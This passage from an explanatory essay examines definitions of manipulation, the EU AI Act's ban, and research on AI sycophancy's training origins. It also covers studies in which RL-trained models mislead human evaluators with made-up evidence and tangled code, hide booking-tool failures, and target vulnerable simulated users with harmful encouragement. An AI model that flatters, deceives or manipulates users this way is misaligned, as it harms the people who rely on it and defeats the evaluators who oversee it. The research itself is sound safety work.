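*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives one of the most influential definitions of manipulation that require intent. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it if they tried to understand what was affecting them. The vulnerabilities include common biases, such as the tendency to follow the crowd, as well as personal fears and circumstances.

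Their definition matches a common experience. People who learn that someone has manipulated them feel "played" because they didn't understand their own reasons at the time. The definition also separates manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, which are both usually open. Susser and colleagues are mainly concerned with people and companies that use technology to manipulate others, so the intention can belong to an advertiser even if the software has none.

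Their view of guilt trips is less convincing. They regard a guilt trip as a failed attempt at manipulation if the target notices it. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects with an example from Barnhill, in which a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. He hides nothing about his method, but it works, and most people would call it manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about nagging and peer pressure, which are hard not to notice.

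Susser and colleagues could reply that the daughter recognised the guilt but not how much it influenced her decision. That may be true in some families. But if defending the definition always requires assuming such a hidden influence, covertness does little to distinguish manipulation from ordinary emotional appeals, because people rarely notice the full effect of those either.

Other accounts weaken the requirement of intent. According to Carroll and colleagues' summary of the philosopher Marcia Baron's *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation*, manipulators needn't be aware of any intention to manipulate. They need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. The father in Barnhill's example would still qualify if he thought he was just being honest about his worries, so long as he wanted his daughter to stay at home and didn't care how he got her to.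 The philosopher Kate Manne's chapter *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive* also discusses manipulation without scheming. If people's motives can be opaque to them, they can manipulate others unwittingly.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. *Rethinking Manipulation* later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully. On this view, manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. For example, some people share fake news to show which group they belong to. They needn't want anyone to believe something false, but they don't choose what to share in order to give others good reasons.

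This account is much easier to apply to software because it concerns what explains an influence rather than what anyone intended. A related essay, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, focuses on non-accidental rather than intended influence, which can include the influence of recommender systems and generative AI. A trained habit is non-accidental in this sense even if it involves no planning.

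### Three test cases

The definitions can be tried out on three cases, none of which involves working out what the words will do to the listener.

The first tactic is a guilt trip learned from fiction. A user tells a chatbot that he will miss his mother's birthday because of work, and it replies, "After everything she gave up for you." The chatbot produces this line because similar lines tend to follow confessions like his in novels. Carroll and colleagues mention novels as a source of manipulative behaviour in training data, and point out that manipulation can be too subtle for developers to filter out.

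In the second case, a chatbot tells a user that her business plan is brilliant, because raters preferred flattering replies during training. In the third, a new salesperson follows a script and tells every customer that only two are left at this price. She has never thought about why the script includes that line and wouldn't know how to sell without it.

| Account | Guilt trip from a novel | Flattery learned from ratings | Salesperson with a script |
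|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues' test for intent | The model has no intent. | The model has no intent, although training gave it an incentive. | The script's author had intent, but the salesperson has none about how the line works. |
| Susser and colleagues | Not manipulation: nobody intended it, and the user can see it. | Not manipulation by the model, but possibly by a developer who knew. | Manipulation by the author, through the salesperson. |
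| Baron | Not manipulation, as the model has no aim. | Not manipulation by the model, but possibly by a reckless developer. | Manipulation by the salesperson too, if she wants the sale and is reckless about how she gets it. |
| Klenk | Probably manipulation. | Manipulation. | Manipulation. |

The salesperson reading a script is the easiest case, because someone else chose the tactic. The scriptwriter knew that scarcity makes people hurry, and the words work on customers whether or not the salesperson knows it too. An operator who writes manipulative instructions for a chatbot is in the scriptwriter's position, as were the DeepMind researchers when they told Gemini to use guilt and fear. Baron's account fits an operator well if they only set a goal and don't care how the chatbot reaches it. The DeepMind researchers' second condition would have come close to that case if they had not also told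 the model not to deceive anyone.

No one intended the guilt trip to influence the user. The novelist may have wanted to show a character manipulating her son, but wasn't trying to influence a chatbot user years later. Developers didn't choose the line, and the user didn't request it. Any account of manipulation that requires someone to have an aim therefore implies that no manipulation took place, even though the user may cancel his work trip for the same reason that the character's son did.

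Flattery learned from ratings lies between the two. No one wrote the compliments, but raters' choices made them more likely, much as a sales team might keep using a line that sells, even if no one on the team knows why it does. A developer that sees this and releases the model anyway bears some responsibility. Whether it manipulated users or was merely negligent depends on what it knew and wanted, which nobody can determine from the model's replies.

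Klenk's account gives the most natural verdict on all three cases, but it may classify too much as manipulation. The chatbot produces the guilt trip because it is a probable continuation, not because it aims to reveal reasons. The same is true of everything that a pure imitator writes, including sound advice. If the chatbot tells the woman from the first section that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, it would be absurd to call that manipulation, even though the chatbot says it because nurses and doctors often write it.

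One way to save the account is to trace the explanation back to the people who wrote and selected the training examples. Nurses wrote their advice to give patients good reasons, and developers who choose such advice for fine-tuning often do so because it is accurate and clear. The aim of revealing reasons then indirectly explains the chatbot's advice. No comparable aim explains the guilt trip or the flattery. This repair is my suggestion rather than Klenk's. Its drawback is that two identical replies could differ in whether they were manipulative because of where the model had learned them, which a listener could never find out.

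A more basic problem is that definitions requiring intent can't help us find out whether AI systems need to plan in order to manipulate. If manipulation requires a plan by definition, a system without plans can't manipulate, and no experiment could show otherwise. We still wouldn't know how much such a system could influence people, or how badly their decisions would turn out. It therefore seems better to describe the tactic, its effect on people and any plan behind it separately. The DeepMind policy studies, which did not test for a plan, found manipulative tactics in roughly one reply in eleven, and considerable influence that didn't grow noticeably as the tactics became more common.

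Intent still matters for judging how much blame people deserve and for predicting how a system will behave. A system that plans may switch to a new tactic when developers train away the old one, whereas a system with only a bad habit should stop once the habit is gone.

### The European Union's ban

Lawmakers have to decide what counts as manipulation before philosophers agree on a definition. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

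Chang and colleagues read the article as covering systems that manipulate people unintentionally as well as those built to do so. The words "or the effect" partly support this reading, since nobody need have intended the change in behaviour. A recital in the Act adds that the company behind a system need not have intended significant harm. But "purposefully" applies to the techniques, so a strict reading would exclude the novel's guilt trip, because no one chose that technique for any purpose.

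In its non-binding guidelines on the prohibited practices, the European Commission reads the word more broadly, to include techniques that are designed to undermine people's autonomy or that "objectively aim" to do so. It also recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. On this reading, a developer can't escape the ban simply by showing that it never asked for the tactic.

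It is less clear what a learned habit could objectively aim at. Of the four axes, incentive may offer the best answer. If training rewarded a model for pleasing people regardless of accuracy, its flattery in a sense has a purpose, whatever the model computes as it writes. A guilt trip that the model merely copied from fiction was not rewarded in this way, so it would be harder to bring under the ban.

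The neighbouring prohibition, on systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, doesn't contain the word "purposefully". It also applies to either a system's objective or its effect. A chatbot that regularly frightened elderly users into giving up their savings could fall under it even if nobody could identify a purposeful technique.

Harm may be a bigger obstacle than intent. Akbulut and colleagues point out that ethical experiments can't cause significant harm, so their participants could lose at most a small bonus. They also suggest that minor harms to individuals could add up across a society, but Article 5 requires significant harm. If a chatbot flattered the woman with high blood pressure into staying off her tablets and she had a stroke, the harm would certainly be significant. A regulator would still have to show that the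 flattery was a purposefully manipulative technique, and that without it she would have started taking the tablets again.

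## Where a model's habit of agreeing with the user comes from

A chatbot that congratulates the woman with high blood pressure on stopping her tablets may have learned to do so from imitating people, who often agree with each other in writing, or from raters who liked agreeable replies. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with, flatters or gives way to users at the cost of accuracy or good advice. Sycophancy is a good case for testing which explanation is right because a few developers publish copies of their models, called checkpoints, from each stage of training. Researchers can test these to see when the habit appears.

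### The case against the raters

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early evidence, which was mixed. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in large base versions of Google's PaLM, and instruction training increased it. But when the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models, they showed little or no sycophancy.

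Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, then made what became the standard argument that human raters contribute to sycophancy. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback, and found sycophancy in every one. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they often abandoned correct answers when the user expressed doubt. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

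Sharma and colleagues tested whether ratings were the cause by having GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They used these labels to fit a statistical model that predicted which reply the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

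Researchers also studied replies to users who believed a misconception. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred a convincing endorsement of the misconception to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the endorsement 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 drafts.

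Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy grew as Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic when that training began, so they concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) points out that later papers often attributed sycophancy to preference training without testing the earlier stages. OpenAI's account of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 seemed to fit that explanation.

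### How approval amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how ratings could have this effect. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, whose strength is β, the ideal solution gives each reply to a prompt

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". High-scoring replies gain probability at the expense of the rest, and a smaller β allows a larger change. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.)

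Suppose the chatbot can only congratulate the woman or correct her. Dividing one probability by the other gives

new odds of congratulating = starting odds × exp((reward for congratulating − reward for correcting) / β)

If congratulating her scores higher by β, the odds that the model does so rise by a factor of e, about 2.72. A model that at first congratulated her 50% of the time, at odds of 1 to 1, ends up doing so 73% of the time. One that started at 10%, or 1 to 9, ends up at 23%. An advantage of 2β multiplies the odds by 7.39 and raises the same two models to 88% and 45%.

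In this idealized picture, approval can only amplify replies that earlier training already made possible. A model that had no chance of congratulating her still has none, since multiplying zero by anything gives zero. But this limit rules out few replies, because pretrained models give almost every reply some small probability. An advantage of 5β raises a reply's probability from one in a thousand to about one in eight.

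A slight preference among raters can matter if the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak. If raters choose the congratulation 53% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts its reward advantage at ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, this advantage multiplies the odds that the model congratulates the user by 3.3, which raises a 10% probability to 27%.

Real models can agree with or correct a user in many different words. The odds of agreement are then multiplied by the average of exp(reward / β) among agreeing replies, divided by the same average among correcting ones. The exponential gives so much weight to high scores that a few replies can determine whether the odds rise or fall. Suppose that every correction scores 0, while 99% of agreeing replies score −0.1 and the other 1% score 5. Agreement scores slightly worse on average, but its odds more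 than double at β = 1 and fall slightly at β = 10.

The reward summarizes what past raters chose and does not predict how the woman will react. It is used in training, before she writes her message. The trained model congratulates her more often because training made that reply more probable. Developers can also use a reward model to choose among drafts during a conversation, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the British experiments. This also favours high-scoring replies, but it does so by comparing alternatives at runtime.

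### How much raters and reward models favour agreement

The same formula reduces agreement when correction earns a higher reward than agreement. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which a simulated user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As the number of drafts grew, choosing the best-scoring one produced more agreement on those questions and less on the rest. These reward models would therefore push a model towards correction more often than towards sycophancy.

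Human choices show a similarly weak preference. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how much replies in three datasets validated the user. People chose the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies. The margin was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries.

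The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim was true. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the results varied widely by dataset, with a difference of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement more when they rate replies to their own prompts, because they share any mistake in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

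Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that raters could be right to prefer agreement and still teach a model to agree with false claims. If most users in a dataset make true claims, the model may learn that agreement is rewarded and then agree with users who are wrong.

Automated judges can favour agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that they considered likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They then trained a small Llama model against written grading criteria that emphasized those values. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with criteria that played those values down.

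### Agreement before preference training

Yang and colleagues tested every major checkpoint of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used three benchmarks. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct maths or medical answer when the user argues back. The second, from Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, where 50% would be neutral. The third scores personal advice on how far it validates the user, avoids direct guidance and accepts questionable assumptions.

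| Benchmark | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
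| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Sycophantic advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The pattern is clearest for advice, where nearly all of the increase had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

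Preference training sometimes mattered more than the 92% figure suggests. Tülu 3 sided with users' opinions 72.1% of the time as a base model and 92.0% after preference training, and more than a third of that increase came from preference training itself. OLMo 3's largest increase on the same test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It isn't obvious why rewarding correct answers would make a model agree more with users' political opinions.

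If imitation has already made a model sycophantic, correcting the reward may not be enough. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from rising above the starting model's rate, so a model that starts with a high rate would keep it.

Yang and colleagues also searched the training data. In each model they found a direction of internal activity associated with agreeing answers, and they measured how strongly training examples activated it. Fine-tuning and preference-training examples activated it to a broadly similar degree, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. This difference in volume is weak evidence that fine-tuning contributes more to the habit, because preference training works by contrasting two replies, and a small number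 of contrasts might have more effect than many separate examples. In all three model families, the preferred replies activated the direction more than the rejected ones.

### Preference training without human approval

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3. They challenged its correct answers to multiple-choice questions with short objections such as "That's wrong! Try again." The model abandoned them 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO). In Tülu 3, DPO slightly reduced the rate.

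In this stage, OLMo 3 learned from pairs of replies, and no human raters chose between them. For about half of the pairs, its developers used a reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as the preferred reply and one from a much smaller version as the rejected reply. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged replies from a pool of models. The large Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one.

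Almost none of the training pairs showed a user disputing a fact, and the winning replies did not agree with users more often than the losing ones. But when Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on the Qwen pairs alone, it gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the winning and losing replies, the rate fell to 0.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the winning replies produced less than half the increase that DPO did. The habit evidently passed from one model to another through small differences spread over many pairs.

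This has the form of preference training, but it can make a model more agreeable without anyone having approved of agreement. It resembles training a model to imitate one model and avoid imitating another. A rise in sycophancy during preference training therefore doesn't by itself show that raters' approval caused it.

Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised OLMo 3's rate of abandoning correct answers by only 3.3 percentage points. Their simulated users offered reasons and citations, and even before DPO the model abandoned 60.5% of its correct answers in response. The shorter objections that Blank and colleagues used left more room for an increase.

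### Firmness, push and flip

A model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs the answer's initial lead. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately, using multiple-choice questions so that they could read off the probability of each option:

- **Firmness** is the logarithm of the probability of the model's own answer minus the logarithm of the probability of the answer the user will suggest, before the user suggests it.
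- **Push** is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead.
- A **flip** happens when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice, which requires a push at least as large as the firmness.

A base model might give the right answer a probability of 50% and a particular wrong answer 25%, so its firmness is ln(50/25), or about 0.7. A post-trained model that gives the same answers 96% and 0.5% has a firmness of about 5.3. If the user suggests the wrong answer, and this lowers the base model's firmness by 1 and the post-trained model's by 3, only the base model switches to the wrong answer. Counting changed answers would make the post-trained model look less sycophantic, although the suggestion lowered its firmness three times as much.

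Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each consisting of a base model and its descendants. Post-training made the models two to twenty times as firm but usually changed their accuracy by only a few points. Firmer models resist correction when they are wrong as well as bad suggestions when they are right.

Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models also gave more weight to some sources than others, and a professor's statement generally moved them further than one from a stranger who was nearly always wrong. Ten such comparisons across the lineages and four sets of questions gave 200 cases. In 196 of them, the suggestion that had the stronger effect on the base model also had the stronger effect on its released descendant. Post-training made the differences several times larger in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but not in the Llama 3.1 models.

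Part of this effect has little to do with deferring to anyone. Writing "One of the listed options is B" raised the probability of B at least half as much as a professor's saying that the answer was B.

Capitulation, Yao and colleagues' term for giving way in conversation, was by contrast more common after post-training. In their test, the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that gave usable results mostly kept their answers, and almost never changed the ones they held most firmly. Every post-trained checkpoint gave way more often than its base model did at the same level of firmness. Released models typically abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

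When the user named another answer instead, firmness did little to stop most of the post-trained models from switching to it. OLMo-2 switched on every question it had answered most firmly. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's opinion as evidence would switch less often when it had good grounds for its own answer. Qwen2.5-Instruct behaved more like that, so post-training doesn't necessarily remove the ability to treat the user's opinion as evidence.

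Capitulation appeared after post-training, even without approval-based training. Tülu 3 gave way most readily after supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimization (DPO) then reduced the tendency. In OLMo-2, the tendency grew at every stage. The example replies used in supervised fine-tuning may include many in which the assistant apologizes and corrects itself when a user objects. A model could learn from these to apologize after an objection without learning to check whether the objection is right.

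### Reconciling the results

In both stage-by-stage studies, much of the habit was in place before preference training. Their results for base models seem to conflict. These models abandoned 59–78% of their correct answers in Yang's tests but kept most of them when Yao's simulated users merely objected. The form of the objection probably explains much of this difference. Yang's users argued for their view, and when Yao's users named another answer, the Llama 3.1 base model switched about half the time. The same model, from which Tülu 3 was trained, abandoned 59% of its correct answers in Yang's tests. Base models also change their answers easily and often write garbled replies that are hard to score.

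*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with these findings. It compared five base models with their post-trained versions, using suggested answers and other misleading cues. Four of the base models flipped on fewer than 5% as many questions as their post-trained versions did. Firmness can't explain this, because base models hold their answers less firmly and so should flip more. The gap may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues chose the questions. They counted only those a model had answered correctly without the cue, so a base model that did poorly with the question format would have had fewer chances to flip. They also included cues that don't involve a user's opinion, such as mislabelled examples. An explicit suggestion by the user left the clearest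 trace inside the base models, which is at least consistent with Yao's finding.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested a much larger set of models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They presented short moral stories, such as one about someone who feeds peanuts to a friend with a deadly allergy. They then inserted a verdict as though the model had given it, and had the user disagree. Here, even base models gave way in most lineages, perhaps because the researchers had chosen the verdict for them and they had no particular reason to stand by it. Post-training then raised or lowered how much they gave way on average.

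Huang and Cai also found that post-training largely determines which questions a model gives in to pressure on. They tried to predict these questions for the final version of Tülu 3 8B, after accounting for how it behaved without pressure. Using its DPO checkpoint as the predictor removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a model with different post-training from the same base removed only 19%. Preference training can therefore change which questions a model is sycophantic on even when its average score hardly changes, as in several of Yang's comparisons.

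### Imitation of models that people had rated

Approval may have shaped these models indirectly, as with the fine-tuned models in the persuasion experiments. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on approval wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning data for the models they studied.

This influence reaches base models too. OLMo 3 became much more likely to abandon its verdict in Huang and Cai's tests after its developers added instructions and replies to the later part of its pretraining data. Qwen2.5, the only base model in Gupta's study that readily changed its answers, was trained partly on text from earlier post-trained Qwen models. Perez, Wei and nostalgebraist tested models that predate most chatbot text on the web. Those tests would be cleaner evidence, but their results conflict.

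*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of evidence for an early origin. The researchers found an internal direction for sycophancy in OLMo 3 within the first 0.22% of its pretraining. Steering the finished model along this early direction still made it more sycophantic. The model had evidently learned to represent sycophancy during pretraining, although a model can represent a trait without showing it unprompted.

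Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, because few developers release their checkpoints. Yao and colleagues found similar deference in base models of up to 72 billion parameters, but nobody outside the leading companies can trace how the habit develops as those companies train their models. Yang and colleagues also relied on language models to judge most replies. Yao and colleagues avoided this by reading probabilities directly, which limited them to single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions.

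Imitation training therefore seems enough to produce much of the sycophancy in these models, if imitation includes copying other models. Training for approval can strengthen the habit, but how much depends on which answers the raters and reward models score highly.

### What agreeing requires of a listener model

To defer to a claim in the prompt, a model needs at most a learned association. It can learn that a professor's answer is usually right without representing what the user wants to hear. Merely mentioning an option can also make a model more likely to choose it, even if the model has no representation of the user.

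A model can also give in by association, because an objection makes an apology more probable. Compliance that hardly depends on how firmly the user objects fits this explanation well. The model could instead be using one-step prediction, in which it predicts that the user will be annoyed and chooses its answer to avoid that. Yao's tests can't exclude this, but the models had to answer at once with a single letter, so they couldn't write out alternatives and compare them.

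Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. The models may have been tailoring their replies to the user, but some of the increase seems to come from personal conversation in general. An earlier conversation with somebody else also raised inappropriate agreement, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. A model can associate personal conversation with agreeable replies even when it has no information about the user.

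## Training on approval: misled judges, simulated users and the GPT-4o update

Models trained to win approval have learned to influence people without being told to. Besides agreeing with users, a model can make a wrong answer look right or learn which users will reward it for bad advice. Researchers have produced both of these effects by training on real or simulated approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

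### Wrong answers that look right

People who rate a model's answers often can't check them fully. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on such ratings improves a model's answers or only makes them more convincing. The researchers chose two tasks with answers they could verify. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test for that problem, and problems had 34 hidden tests on average.

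The team fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate existing arguments and correct programs, then applied standard reinforcement learning. For the reading task, it tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and one on public votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, it didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so it trained the model on an imitation of human checking rather than on people's approval. People typically checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule agreed with evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

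Thirty-five experienced readers and ten engineering and computer science students judged outputs from before and after the reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The students could write and run their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Increase in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
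|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more accurate. The last column covers only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so it reflects how convincing the errors were rather than how many there were. With the first reward, evaluators were right less than half the time. Because accuracy barely changed, the figures in that row imply that evaluators accepted about eleven more wrong answers and about five fewer right ones for every hundred they judged.

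Most individual evaluators got worse at judging outputs, even though they didn't put in less effort. The programmers spent slightly longer on outputs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. When the team rewarded models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the choice of reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

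Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics about economic benefits, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. The original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. The trained model argued for the same answer throughout, and its mistakes about cause and effect were subtler.

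The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

A person who used these tactics would probably have thought about what a busy evaluator checks, but training can produce the same tactics by making whatever scored well more frequent. The models had no information about any particular evaluator, but a program that handles small, simple inputs will pass simple tests whoever writes them, and almost everyone finds an argument more convincing if it doesn't contradict itself. The models may have represented a typical evaluator, but the results can be explained without assuming that they did.

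Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method on their own programming model, where it did little better than guessing. The same method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code. Wen's model may have had no internal signal of deception, or the method may have targeted the wrong signal.

The time limit probably made evaluators unusually easy to persuade on the reading task. Most people need around a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. Paid raters are often similarly short of time, but someone with plenty of time would be harder to mislead.

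### Simulated users who reward bad advice

When a chatbot learns from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the person rating a reply also wrote the message before it, so the model has some information about its judge. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might learn from this. Language models simulated all the users, and the researchers designed the feedback so that harmful replies could earn good ratings.

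The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model whose safety training already prevented almost all of the harmful behaviour the researchers were looking for. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to make the best-rated conversations more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and used the updated model in the next round. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits thumbs-up data because it needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, rather than the pairs of replies that DPO uses.

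| Situation | Turns | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | 1 | Supporting a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage the user, and even advise on how to do it |
| Help with a booking | 2 | Hiding that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | 2 | Getting the user to take the risk, which the simulation made enjoyable | To leave out the drawbacks |
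| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds, and they became more extreme as training continued. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. KTO could reinforce only replies that the model itself produced, so the harmful replies must have developed from small variations in its initially acceptable ones.

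Users would probably not all reward encouragement to take drugs, so the team made most users in the therapy-style conversations respond well to good advice and only a vulnerable minority respond well to harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and to give the others appropriate advice.

Even such a small group can affect what a model learns. Suppose that, of 100 users, 98 give a thumbs-up only to good advice and two only to encouragement. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the users apart and respond accordingly gets all 100. Targeting the two users gains only two thumbs-up but loses none from the others, so training can keep pushing the model towards it.

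### What targeting requires

The researchers had another language model write the users' backgrounds. The descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others implied that the users were independent. A model could respond to these cues by association, becoming more likely to give encouragement when a description suggested dependence, without working out what the user would do next.

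Williams and colleagues found that the exact difference between the groups didn't matter, and that models learned to target the vulnerable users even when the descriptions didn't say those users were gullible. This is consistent with a model learning to respond to whatever cue happened to predict good ratings. They compare the targeting to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. The trigger can be a meaningless word, so a backdoor doesn't require the model to understand people.

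Even so, this requires a more detailed model of the listener than plain flattery does, because the trained model must represent something that distinguishes one user from another. With real users, the signs of dependence might be spread over a long conversation. To test whether the trained model had also learned why the cue mattered, researchers could give it new information about what a user would reward and see whether its replies changed without further training.

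To look for a plan in the model's written reasoning, the team gave a model that had trained with 10% vulnerable users a private scratchpad to reason in before replying. When the model encouraged harmful behaviour, it almost always wrote there that this was for the user's own good. It often expressed willingness to manipulate or deceive the user for that supposed benefit, and occasionally stated a harmful aim outright. Sometimes it misread the user's situation to justify the encouragement.

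The model had learned its behaviour without a scratchpad, so the written reasoning, which looks like planning, can't have been necessary for it. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they already want to do. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches a reply. But the model could sometimes cite the right user traits as reasons for treating people differently, although nobody had trained it to explain this. Its reasoning evidently had access to what it had learned about those traits.

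### What a second turn adds

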